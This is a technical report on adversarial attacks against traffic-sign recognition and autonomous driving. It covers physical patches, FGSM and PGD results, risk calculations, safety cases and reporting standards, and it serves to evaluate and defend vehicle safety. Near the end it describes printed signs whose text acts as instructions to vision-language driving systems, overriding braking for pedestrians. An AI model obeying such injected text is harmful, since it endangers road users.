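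*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the opposite kind of attack, which makes a system report a sign that is not there. The researchers drove production cars past their fake signs ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. Between runs, they moved the car away to clear its memory. A false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of all runs.

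The two studies used different attacks and cars, so memory may not explain the whole gap. A car that displays a sign may not slow down, because some cars only inform the driver, while others use the recognised limit to set their speed. Neither study supports a general success rate for "commercial cars", especially since the two hiding attacks that worked were completely reliable.

### When the planner or controller overrules the model

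Wong and colleagues attacked TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for simulated driving. All three systems use camera images, and the researchers did not change their code. The attacker knew the driving model's parameters but had no access to the other software. The attacker could also place a printed patch in the scene, and its pixel values had no ε limit because the patch did not have to be inconspicuous.

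Patches meant to stop the car worked against all three systems. With TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor one designed without correcting for lighting stopped the car. Wong and colleagues had turned off the simulator's lighting on the patch because it bleached the colours, so a printed patch might work less well in real sunlight.

Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane failed at first, even though they changed the driving model's output. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these points lead too far from the next GPS target, the software steers towards the target instead. A PID controller then turns the planned direction into a steering command, using the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

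When Wong and colleagues disabled TCP's GPS-based rules, the patch made the car leave its lane. The patch failed against NEAT even with the rules disabled, probably because the PID controller smoothed out the error. But when they replaced NEAT's predicted direction with a constant turn, the car left its lane, so the controller could smooth out a weak or brief error but not a large, sustained one.

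They calculate that TCP's rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. A tester who measured only the model's output would have counted these attacks as successes. The rules kept the car on its route, but none stopped it from braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision on a real road.

The vehicle's physical limits can also prevent a model error from becoming a driving failure. For example, a car that has already begun to brake for a stop sign may stop in time even if the detector then stops detecting the sign. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues of attacks that hide objects from a detector. Existing attacks failed at the vehicle level because their designers had not considered factors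 such as braking limits, steering rates and camera position. Including these factors in the attack's design raised its success rate by about 70%.

### FGSM and PGD on small research cars

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran both attacks on two small research vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3. The published measurements come from the Yahboom, which has the faster computer. The Yahboom followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second using a ResNet-18 network. Its software takes the lower half of each camera frame, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and normalises it. The network then outputs the point on the road to steer towards.

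The researchers applied FGSM and PGD after cropping and normalisation, directly before the network. They state a budget of 1 in normalised units, which is 57 to 58 levels out of 255 when multiplied by the standard deviations of the colour channels. This is more than the 51 levels that Lu and colleagues called very large. However, ε is 0.3 in an excerpt from the experiment's log, which would be about 17 levels.

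The researchers made ten runs per condition, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. They measured steering deviation as the average difference between the steering value under attack and the mean value in runs without an attack.

| Condition | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | Baseline | Baseline |
| FGSM | 0.272 | +24% | −21% |
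| PGD | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Random noise in the camera image | 0.196 | +8% | −1% |
| Artificial delay | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | −7% | +4% |

PGD slowed the car's computer so much because it ran on the same processor as the driving software. In the log excerpt, an unattacked frame took about 20 milliseconds. A 35-fold increase would bring that to about 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 0.7 to 1.4 metres. Nguyen and colleagues applied PGD only to every third frame to limit this load. The artificial delay reduced the frame rate slightly more than PGD did but caused far less steering deviation, so most of PGD's effect on steering probably came from the altered images.

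The PGD result less clearly reflects a well-aimed perturbation. The attack started from a random point within the budget, where a pixel value could already be up to 57 levels from the original. Ten steps of 0.01 could then move it by only about 6 levels, so much of the final perturbation was probably random noise. Noise added to the camera image also caused considerable steering deviation, though the researchers did not match its strength to ε. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how PGD compares with FGSM at a given budget.

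The projected lane lines changed the steering about as much as FGSM did, and required a projector instead of access to the software. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure lane departures or collisions, so these steering figures cannot be converted into a rate of driving failures. Because the network predicts a position instead of a class, the experiment has no misclassification rate either.

### Detection and delay in cloud-assisted driving

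In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tested a Duckiebot, a small robot car that sends its camera frames to a server. The server runs the YOLOv8 detector, finds the lane, and returns speed and turning commands.

The frames were attacked on the server at ε = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, reported as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, these budgets are actually about 2.6/255, 5.1/255 and 10.2/255. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

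| Attack at ε = 0.04 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 |

At ε = 0.02, PGD often caused the detector to label stop signs and traffic lights as vehicles or as background. A car may drive past a stop sign that its detector labels as background, but brake for one that it mistakes for a vehicle.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel measured driving in a separate experiment, in which they delayed or dropped network traffic but left the images unaltered. The car stopped at all three stop signs on its track with a delay of 100 milliseconds and at none with 150. At 250 milliseconds, or with 5% of data packets lost, it left its lane and failed to complete laps. The study shows that small perturbations can make the detector fail and that network delay can make the car miss stops, but it does not measure how often a given ε makes the car miss a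 stop.

Delay also complicates any test that computes an attack while the vehicle is driving. If PGD adds 150 milliseconds to each frame, a missed stop might result from the delay alone. A tester can separate the effect of the delay from that of the perturbation by running the same computation but passing the original image to the network. Nguyen and colleagues included similar sham attacks among their controls. In a simulator, the tester can instead pause the simulation while the attack runs.

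### Collisions in simulation and the speed of attacks

Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025), in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, measured collisions directly. They attacked the camera images with FGSM and with SimBA, a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Both caused collisions in over 60% of simulated urban runs, compared with 12% without an attack. On simulated motorways the rate was over 95%, compared with 3% without one.

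These figures show that errors from pixel attacks can pass through a complete driving system and cause crashes. But even the most efficient attack would have to run at least 60 times faster to meet the 50-millisecond limit Huang and colleagues set for a vehicle's response. That implies about three seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 42 metres. The collision rates therefore describe what would happen if an attacker had much faster computation.

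On the Yahboom, by contrast, FGSM added only 24% to the processing time. Computing one gradient step through a small network can be fast enough for a slow research car, but attacking a larger driving system or using a more thorough attack may take far too long. An attacker could still use a perturbation prepared in advance, such as the pattern that Zhang and colleagues added to whole driving videos.

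For their taxonomy of attacks on autonomous vehicles, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched 9,748 papers and kept 21 that reported a failure of a whole vehicle, 18 of them on cars and three on drones. Most of the experiments took place in simulators. Thirteen of the papers attack perception, seven attack networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and one attacks planning.

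They describe how each kind of model error typically affects the vehicle. Wrong steering predictions usually take it off its path, sometimes into a wall. Missed or false objects lead to crashes or sudden changes of speed, and wrong labels can make a car ignore a traffic sign or signal. SlowTrack, an attack on tracking, inserts false objects to overload the perception software, and its designers report crashes in 95% of cases. A test that counts wrong labels would not detect this effect, because the harm comes from the extra processing time.

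The 21 papers can't show how often a model error becomes a driving failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded studies that reported model errors but no vehicle failure, so nearly every attack in their sample made the vehicle fail. A fair estimate would also need to count attacks that changed the model's output but not the driving, such as the steering patches that TCP overrode.

A pixel budget applies to only some of these attacks. The taxonomy lists six papers on attacks that manipulate a model's input inside the vehicle while the vehicle is driving. Twelve papers involve changes to the surroundings or interference with the sensors, including printed road patches that resemble dirt and white dots that lead cars into the opposite lane.

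### What a pixel budget can predict about driving

A test with a pixel budget supports the clearest prediction when the classifier makes almost no errors under a strong attack. Camera noise within that budget should then cause few misread signs for the later stages to correct. The detector may still miss a sign altogether, and the prediction doesn't cover that failure unless the tester also attacked the detector.

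We can infer much less about the vehicle from a high misclassification rate, because the rate does not show how the errors are spread over time. Suppose an attack at 8/255 causes the classifier to misread 43% of frames. It might misread 43% of the signs in every frame and never misread the others, or it might misread every sign in 13 of its 30 frames. If the vehicle takes a majority vote over each sign's frames, it would get 43% of the signs wrong in the first case and none in the second.

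A tester can distinguish these cases with GTSRB's 30 images of each physical sign. At each ε, the tester can report the share of signs that the classifier gets wrong in at least one frame, in most frames and in all frames. If the vehicle's own tracking software is available, it can replace these simple rules. Testing one fixed perturbation across all 30 images is also worthwhile, because attacking each frame separately assumes that the attacker can recompute the perturbation as the car moves.

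To find out how ε affects driving, the tester has to run the complete system at several budgets and record the label, the tracked sign, the planned path and the vehicle's movement. Repeating the drives without an attack, and with random noise of the same size, shows how many failures are due to the perturbation's direction. If misclassification rises sharply at 2/255 but the car still stops correctly at 8/255, the tester can use the records to find which later stage prevented the failure. That protection has been shown only for the situations tested, and a change to the tracking or planning software may remove it. The safety argument has to cover how serious a missed stop is and how rare it must be.

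Even a complete set of such tests would cover only changes within the budget. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge the distance to an obstacle. The stripes are plainly visible, and the error is in depth, which a sign classifier does not estimate.

Some attacks work without making the model misidentify anything. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes signs whose wording acts as an instruction to driving systems that process both images and text. The signs succeeded in 81.8% of tests on one such system, DriveLM. In one example, a sign reading "Turn left" changed the system's decision from braking to turning while pedestrians were crossing. The researchers found that such signs could override safety considerations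 even when the model still recognised the pedestrians.

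## Using the results in a safety argument

A manufacturer that wants to show its vehicle is safe has to estimate how often the vehicle will cause harm. The misclassification rate at a given perturbation budget supplies only part of that estimate, because it applies only when an attack has altered the image. A vehicle on the road may almost never encounter such an image, and most misread signs do not cause a crash.

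### From a conditional rate to a risk

For one kind of perturbation, the risk is a product of four factors:

harms per hour = N × p × m × h

N is the number of signs the vehicle meets per hour, p is the share of those signs whose images are perturbed, m is the misclassification rate on those images, and h is the chance that a misclassification leads to harm. The tracking, planning and control stages affect h because they can correct an error or make it worse.

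Suppose a car meets 20 signs an hour and one sign in 100,000 carries an attack at 8/255. The classifier misreads 43% of attacked signs, and one misreading in 100,000 causes harm. The attack then causes 20 × 0.00001 × 0.43 × 0.00001 = 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ harms per hour, or about one in 1.2 billion hours. If the classifier also misreads 5% of unaltered signs, those errors cause about one harm in 100,000 hours, more than 11,000 times as many. With these figures, lowering the clean error rate from 5% to 4.9% would prevent far more harm than making the classifier immune to the attack. This comparison matters when a manufacturer considers adversarial training, which often lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points.

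If someone alters a sign at one dangerous junction, every car that passes encounters it, so p is 1 there, and h might be one in ten. The chance of harm is then 0.43 × 0.1, or 4.3% per passing car. Multiplying fleet-wide averages would miss this case, because the attacker raises p and h together. A manufacturer should therefore calculate the product separately for each scenario and add the results.

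For a deliberate attacker, p is usually unknown. It depends on motive, cost and access, and it can jump after someone publishes a working attack. h is also hard to estimate, because the attacker chooses the place and the moment. m is only a lower bound, but it can't exceed 1, so a stronger attack could raise the estimate in the first example by a factor of 2.3 at most. An error in p could change the estimate by a factor of thousands. Without evidence for p, it is better to leave it out and make a conditional claim, such as "an attacker who can change the classifier's input by up to 8/255 can make it misread at least 43% of signs".

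Random disturbances are easier to handle because a manufacturer can measure how often a given level of camera noise occurs and estimate h by simulating drives. But for these disturbances, m must be the error rate on images with random noise, not the rate under attack.

### Grading errors by danger

A single value of h gives all errors equal weight. Gao and colleagues instead assign a severity level to each pair of true and predicted signs. They adapt failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and multiply each failure's probability by its severity.

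| Severity level | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety risk | "Pedestrian crossing" read as "School crossing" | 0 |
| 1 | Minor effects, unlikely to cause an accident | "Speed limit 60" read as "Go right" | 1 |
| 2 | May lead to a serious accident | "Speed limit 30" read as "Speed limit 80" | 10 |

The risk score is the sum of the severity scores of all errors, divided by the number of test images. The safety score is 1/(1 + risk score). AlexNet, an older convolutional network, made 33 errors at level 2 and 154 at level 1 on half of the GTSRB test set (6,315 images). Its risk score is (33 × 10 + 154)/6,315 = 0.077, which gives a safety score of 92.88%.

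| Attack on AlexNet | Accuracy | Safety score | Level 2 errors | Level 1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.28% | 92.88% | 33 | 154 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 92.15% | 87.37% | 69 | 223 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 46.90% | 45.90% | 539 | 2,053 |

Under FGSM, accuracy fell by 2.13 percentage points and the safety score by 5.51, because the number of dangerous errors doubled. Under PGD, with a smaller budget, accuracy fell by 47.38 points and the safety score by 46.98. The two PGD falls are similar only because the safety score's formula compresses large risks. The underlying risk score rose more than 15-fold, from 0.077 to 1.18. Readers learn more from the counts at each level than from the safety score. They also need the pixel scale of ε, which Gao and colleagues do not state.

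Ranking networks by the severity of their errors can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Under PGD at 0.03, VGG16 was slightly more accurate than EfficientNetB0 (56.77% against 55.47%). But VGG16 made 195 errors at level 2, compared with 118 for EfficientNetB0, and slightly more at level 1. EfficientNetB0 therefore has the lower risk score for any positive scores assigned to the two levels. On ArTS, a second traffic-sign dataset, EfficientNetB0 was more accurate under the same attack but made 40 dangerous errors, compared with 26 for VGG16. A manufacturer can't assume that a network with fewer dangerous errors on one set of signs will have fewer on another.

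The grades are open to challenge. Gao and colleagues assign level 0 to misreading a stop sign as "Go right", although a car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. A manufacturer that grades errors should publish the whole table of grades and have someone outside the development team review it.

They also combined three networks by averaging their predicted probabilities, giving more weight to those with lower risk scores. Under PGD at 0.03, the combination made only 48 errors at level 2, but this attack was probably weaker than the one on the single networks. Another of their voting schemes gave EfficientNetB0 more than half the total weight, so the scheme always chose that network's answer, and its results on unaltered images match EfficientNetB0's exactly. But under PGD, the scheme reached 60.74% accuracy, compared with 55.47% for EfficientNetB0 alone. The combined system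 was apparently tested on a different set of attacked images, which fooled EfficientNetB0 less often. An attack computed against all three networks at once would be a fairer test.

### Weighting errors by how often each input occurs

Test sets rarely contain signs and conditions in the proportions a vehicle encounters. An operating profile describes those proportions. Suppose 90% of the signs a car encounters are in clear daylight, 8% at night and 2% in fog, and the classifier misreads 1%, 5% and 30% of them respectively. Its error rate in use is 0.9% + 0.4% + 0.6% = 1.9%. A test set with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 12%.

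Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine an operating profile with tests of small changes around each input. They estimate the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is smaller than half the class separation, so that all inputs in it should have the same true label.
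2. Estimate from operating data the probability that the next input falls in each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, add the products, and calculate an upper confidence limit.

The overall error rate is λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ, where Opᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ is its error rate.

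They demonstrate the method on points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. The average error rate over all cells is 0.30%, but it rises to 0.49% when cells are weighted by how common inputs are in them, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

The classifier's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate. If the test points also follow the operating profile, both figures estimate the same quantity, so a gap this large suggests that an assumption is wrong. One likely cause is that the method takes the true label of an empty cell from a vote among the classifier's own predictions, so it counts the cell as correct even if the classifier is consistently wrong there.

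Images need further shortcuts because dividing each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image into only five intervals would create a number of cells more than 2,000 digits long. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to a short list of numbers, 16 for CIFAR-10, and use these lists to estimate how common each kind of image is. They then test the surroundings of a random sample of images. For CIFAR-10, they test random changes of up to 0.1 in each value on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels.

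The method rests on seven assumptions, and each could fail for road signs.

| Assumption | How it could fail for road signs |
|---|---|
| The true label stays the same within some distance, and the data are enough to estimate it | A small change can erase the digits on a foggy sign |
| The data follow the operating profile | GTSRB contains only daytime video from German roads |
| All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same label | A closer pair of different signs may be missing from the dataset |
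| In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing | It may consistently misread an unusual or damaged sign |
| Inputs within a cell are equally likely | Camera noise favours small changes, and an attacker chooses the worst one |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | Estimates based on the same recordings share the same errors |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of them | With few recordings at night, the estimated frequencies may be the weakest part |

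Measured noise could replace the fifth assumption, and better recordings would help with the second. However many recordings were used, the result would still not be an estimate for a deliberate attacker, because such an attacker does not draw inputs from any stable profile.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a small wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training made the robot's detector more robust but lowered its average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that the training may have made this detector less reliable overall.

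### Building the safety case

An error rate becomes useful once someone has set a limit for it. Dong and colleagues derive the limit within a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. They must then argue separately that those requirements are complete.

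To find the requirements, experts go through each flow of data in the system and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. In an underwater robot that inspects pipelines, for example, a wrong label from the object detector could make the robot navigate erratically and collide with something. Dong and colleagues link such causes and consequences in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures make the whole system fail. Engineers can then work backwards from a tolerable rate of collisions to a tolerable rate of wrong labels.

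Suppose a car may run at most one stop sign in 10 million, and it does so only if the classifier misreads the sign and the map also lacks it. If the map lacks one stop sign in 1,000, the classifier may misread at most one in 10,000. This calculation assumes the two failures are independent. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may be both unfamiliar to the classifier and missing from the map, and the classifier's limit would then be stricter.

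The limit for the whole system has to come from elsewhere, and Dong and colleagues suggest comparing the system with average human performance, as researchers have done for self-driving cars. For their underwater robot, they note that data on human divers and remote operators might be lacking, and they urge the industry to collect it.

A test at a given perturbation budget can support one of the lower-level claims in a safety argument. If a verifier proves that no change within ε causes an error in a cell, that cell's error rate is zero. If an attack finds an error, the rate is above zero but may still be tiny. If an attack finds no error, the rate may be zero or above zero.

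### Worst-case rates against safety limits

Meyers's thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), compares attack results directly with the limits in safety standards. In a 2023 study included in the thesis, Meyers and two co-authors attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with and without a range of defences, using 100 images per attack. They defined the failure rate as misclassifications divided by computing time. The networks failed about 10⁻⁴ times per second on unaltered images. Under attack, the rate was about 0.1 per second for MNIST and 100 per second for CIFAR-10.

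Meyers compares these rates with limits he draws from IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. He puts the strictest level for a component in continuous operation at 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹² failures per second. Every network exceeded the limits by many orders of magnitude, with or without a defence.

He argues for using attacks because dust, lens flare, poor light and failing sensors also alter images, and some of those alterations may fool the classifier by chance. The failure rate under attack is then an upper estimate of the failure rate in bad conditions. Measuring it also takes little testing, whereas he estimates that a direct check would take between 10⁷ and 10¹² test images for each software change.

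The main objection is that a worst-case rate and a random failure rate are different quantities. Suppose that around every image, one in a million changes of up to 8/255 causes an error. An ideal attack always finds such a change, so the misclassification rate is 100%. If dust and noise produced random changes within the same limit, the classifier would fail on one image in a million. The worst-case rate is an upper bound on the random failure rate, but it is too loose to show whether a car meets a failure-rate limit. Dong and colleagues make a similar point by measuring the share of changes that cause errors instead of checking whether one exists.

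Meyers and his co-authors accept that not all noise makes a classifier more likely to fail. They argue that this hardly matters, because even the failure rate on unaltered images misses the standard. That is a fair reply, but it means the case against the networks rests on their errors on unaltered images, and the attacks add little to it.

Dividing by computing time also makes the failure rate depend on the computer's speed. A network that misreads 1% of images fails once a second on a computer that handles 100 images per second, and ten times a second on one that handles 1,000. The study acknowledges that faster hardware raises the failure rate. In a car, the rate should depend on the number of signs on the road, not the number the computer could process. Under attack, the calculation uses the time taken to create the altered images, so a network looks safer against a slow attack than against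 a fast one that fools it equally often.

The failure-rate limits also need checking. The thesis gives the same figures as failures per second in one table and failures per year in another, and these units differ by a factor of more than 30 million. The figures for continuous operation look like hourly limits converted to seconds, since 10⁻⁹ per hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per second. A manufacturer should take its limits from the standard. The perturbation limit is also unclear, because the study describes it as "1 byte" and a byte can hold any of the 256 levels of a pixel value.

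Meyers reads the standard as requiring every component to meet the limit by itself. On that reading, a manufacturer could not use a map or an attack detector to compensate for the classifier, which the fault tree in the stop-sign example allows. The classifier would be limited to one misreading in 10 million signs on its own, or one in 10,000 with the map. A manufacturer needs to agree with its safety assessor on which limit applies before choosing how many images to test.

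### How much a test without failures can show

Even a perfect test result leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 images, this chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

If a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 independent images, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, the limit for n images with no errors is close to 3/n. One error in 10,000 images would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

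To show that a classifier misreads fewer than one stop sign in 10,000, as the fault tree required, a tester needs about 30,000 independent images without a failure. Without the map, the requirement would be one in 10 million, and the tester would need about 30 million images. Relying on other parts of the vehicle can make a requirement testable, but the manufacturer then needs evidence about those parts too. If engineers retrain the classifier, they have to start the count again, because the earlier images tested a different network.

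Public datasets are far too small for such claims. A perfect score on the GTSRB test set would put an upper bound of about 0.02% on the error rate if its images were independent, but the bound would be 0.7% if the classifier got the images of each of the 421 signs either all right or all wrong.

The images must also represent what the vehicle will meet. Ten thousand pictures of sunny motorways would be weak evidence of how the classifier performs in a city at night. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier version of the method with cells in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They point out that ordinary accuracy tests assume the images are representative and need a large sample to support a claim of high reliability.

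The same formula applies to attacked images, but it supports a narrower claim. If PGD at 4/255 causes no errors on 10,000 independent images, then PGD with the same settings would probably succeed on fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar images. The formula accounts for images that the tester did not sample, but not for perturbations that PGD did not find.

### What standards and law ask for

The most relevant specification for a vehicle's sign classifier is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the AI. ISO marked it "to be revised" in February 2026, so a manufacturer should check which edition is current.

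ISO's August 2024 draft focuses on how to build an assurance argument for each project. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for one document to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The draft has sections on quantitative targets and on the design of metrics and thresholds. A universal value of ε would fit poorly with this approach, so the developer has to choose a budget and justify it for the vehicle in question.

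ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory fault that corrupts the classifier's output. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a classifier that misreads a sign. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on a system's understanding of its surroundings through sensors and software. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to these two older, vehicle-level standards. Evidence for h therefore has to come from work on the whole vehicle, and the team that tests the classifier can't supply it alone.

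Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate, but it gives no numerical perturbation budget. Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval rules, but the Act requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes rules for those vehicles.

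Other documents cover parts of this subject, including formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029-2), safety cases for autonomous products (UL 4600), and the terminology of attacks on machine learning (NIST AI 100-2). A manufacturer that cites any of them to support a budget should quote the clause it relies on.

A manufacturer could justify its budget for a test of chance variation as follows. The largest noise it measured at the classifier's input, across all lighting conditions in the operating profile, was 5 levels. People still read every type of sign correctly at 6 levels. The test therefore used 6/255, which leaves a margin of one level for cameras noisier than those measured. An assessor can dispute each of these statements with a measurement, but could not do so if the manufacturer had written only "8/255, following common practice".

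## Writing the report, with a published study worked through

A reader who has only a misclassification rate and a value of ε can't repeat the test or judge what the rate means. The table lists what else a report should state and, for each item, the wrong conclusion a reader could draw if it were missing.

| Item | What to state | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An attacker, chance variation, or a comparison with people | A pass at the level of camera noise shows protection against attackers |
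| Norm | ℓ∞, ℓ2 or another | A classifier that withstands faint changes everywhere also withstands a large change to a few pixels |
| Pixel scale | The budget as k/255 of the full range | An ε of 0.1 always means 25.5 levels |
| Point of application | Camera frame, crop, resized crop or normalised input | Someone could make the same change to the camera image |
| Ground for the upper limit | The measurement behind it | Every error is the classifier's fault, even on signs that people can't read |
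| Grid | Every budget tested | Accuracy collapses at the smallest budget on the graph |
| Attack settings | Loss, steps, step size, starting points, library and version | A classifier that survives a weak attack is robust |
| Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the same images without an attack | The attack caused every error |
| Test set | Numbers of images and of physical signs, with intervals | A gap of one point between two classifiers is real |
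| Per-class results | Accuracy and common misreadings for each sign | A good average means that every sign is safe |
| Full curve | Robust accuracy at every budget tested | The better classifier at one budget is better at all of them |
| Limits of the claim | Everything the test left out | A classifier that passes at 4/255 is safe on the road |

### How far an omission can mislead

Where in the processing a perturbation is applied can alone shift a result by many percentage points. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) tests a network that classifies signals used to align part of a particle accelerator. The software normalises each signal and pads it on the left before the network receives it. When the attack ignored these steps, the attack tool reported a robust accuracy 9 to 23 points lower than the researchers found after running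 the same attacked signals through the real software. Many of the signals either no longer fooled the network or exceeded the noise limits. When the attack also used a crude noise model, the gap grew to about 70 points. A reader who saw only the tool's figure might have rejected the classifier because it seemed far less robust than it was.

The choice of norm can also change the measured robustness. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness when the same models are tested against attacks under several norms. A report that covers only ℓ∞ should therefore include this limitation in its summary as well as in its methods.

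Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, traced full curves for 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 defended ImageNet models, then ranked the models at different values of ε to measure how the choice of budget affects rankings. Under ℓ2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. They found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above the usual benchmark budget, so most ranking changes under that norm presumably happen below it, at budgets closer to ordinary camera noise.

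As a remedy, they rank models by the area under the whole curve, compared with the best result any model in the group achieves on each image. This avoids picking one ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where even the best result reaches zero. For road signs, that range could include budgets at which people can't read the sign. A vehicle report can include the area as a summary if it also prints the curve.

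The choice of test images needs the same care. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reran an earlier method for proving robustness, got lower results than the published ones, and traced the difference to the images used. The earlier paper described a test on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but its released code used 500. The rerun used 200, which happened to be harder and gave accuracies about two points lower than either of the larger sets. Comparing two classifiers on the same 200 images is still fair, but neither result can be compared fairly with one from another paper.

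Repeated runs on the same images don't make the test set larger. *ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, runs each attack three times on 713 images, takes the majority result for each image, and calculates the interval from those 713 outcomes. Treating all 2,139 runs as separate would have made the interval about 40% narrower. The majority result describes a typical run, so a worst-case test of a sign classifier should instead count an image as a failure if the attack succeeds in any run.

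Even a careful description can leave out an important detail, so Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and the exact model they tested. They mention a re-examination of published defences in which rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. A manufacturer that can't publish its model could give an assessor access to it.

Good reporting can be short. Ismalej and colleagues print each budget as a fraction of 255 and as a decimal, next to the average size of the perturbation after clipping. In a short appendix, *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* gives the loss, the attack's goal, the number and size of the steps, the starting point and the pixel scale.

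### The LISA study and its test set

The study of American road signs by Tadessa and colleagues shows what a reader can and cannot recover from a short report. They trained a small network for 10 passes through the LISA images. Its clean accuracy of 84.93% fell to 12.40% under PGD at ε = 0.05. Under FGSM, accuracy was 17.26% at ε = 0.10 and fell slowly to 7.29% at ε = 0.60.

The study doesn't give the size of its test set, but it can be inferred from the reported accuracies. All 11 different accuracies equal a whole number of images out of 1,234, after rounding. A percentage with two decimals has only about a one-in-eight chance of matching by accident, so 11 accidental matches are extremely unlikely. Twice as many images would also fit, but 1,234 is the simplest explanation. If so, the network classified 1,048 images correctly without an attack and 213 under FGSM at 0.10.

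These counts put bounds on the attack success rate, which the study also omits. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly before it, the attack overturned 1,048 − 213 = 835 correct answers, or 79.7%. But an attack can also correct a wrong answer by accident. If that happened to all 186 images that the network first misclassified, the attack overturned 1,021 correct answers, or 97.4%. The true rate is probably close to 80%, because FGSM pushes the image away from the correct label. Calculating it exactly would require the results for each image.

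The count also lets readers calculate a confidence interval. For 213 correct out of 1,234, the 95% Wilson interval is 15.3% to 19.5%. This is too narrow because the images aren't independent. *Detection of U.S. Traffic Signs* (Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi, 2015) reports that LISA's creators labelled every fifth frame of their videos, so one physical sign can appear in several nearly identical images. If each sign appeared in 10 test images, and the network got either all 10 right or all 10 wrong, the interval would be about three times as wide.

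The same repetition could make the clean accuracy too high. Tadessa and colleagues kept the class proportions the same in the training and test sets, but they don't say whether they kept all the pictures of each sign in the same set. If they didn't, some test images are near copies of training images.

### Two readings of the budget

The study gives ε as a plain decimal and describes the preprocessed images in two ways, first as having a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and elsewhere as having zero mean and unit variance. The first description probably refers to a common setting that subtracts 0.5 from each value and divides the result by 0.5, which stretches the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. An ε of 0.10 means 25.5/255 if the attack added it before this step, or 12.75/255 if the attack added it afterwards.

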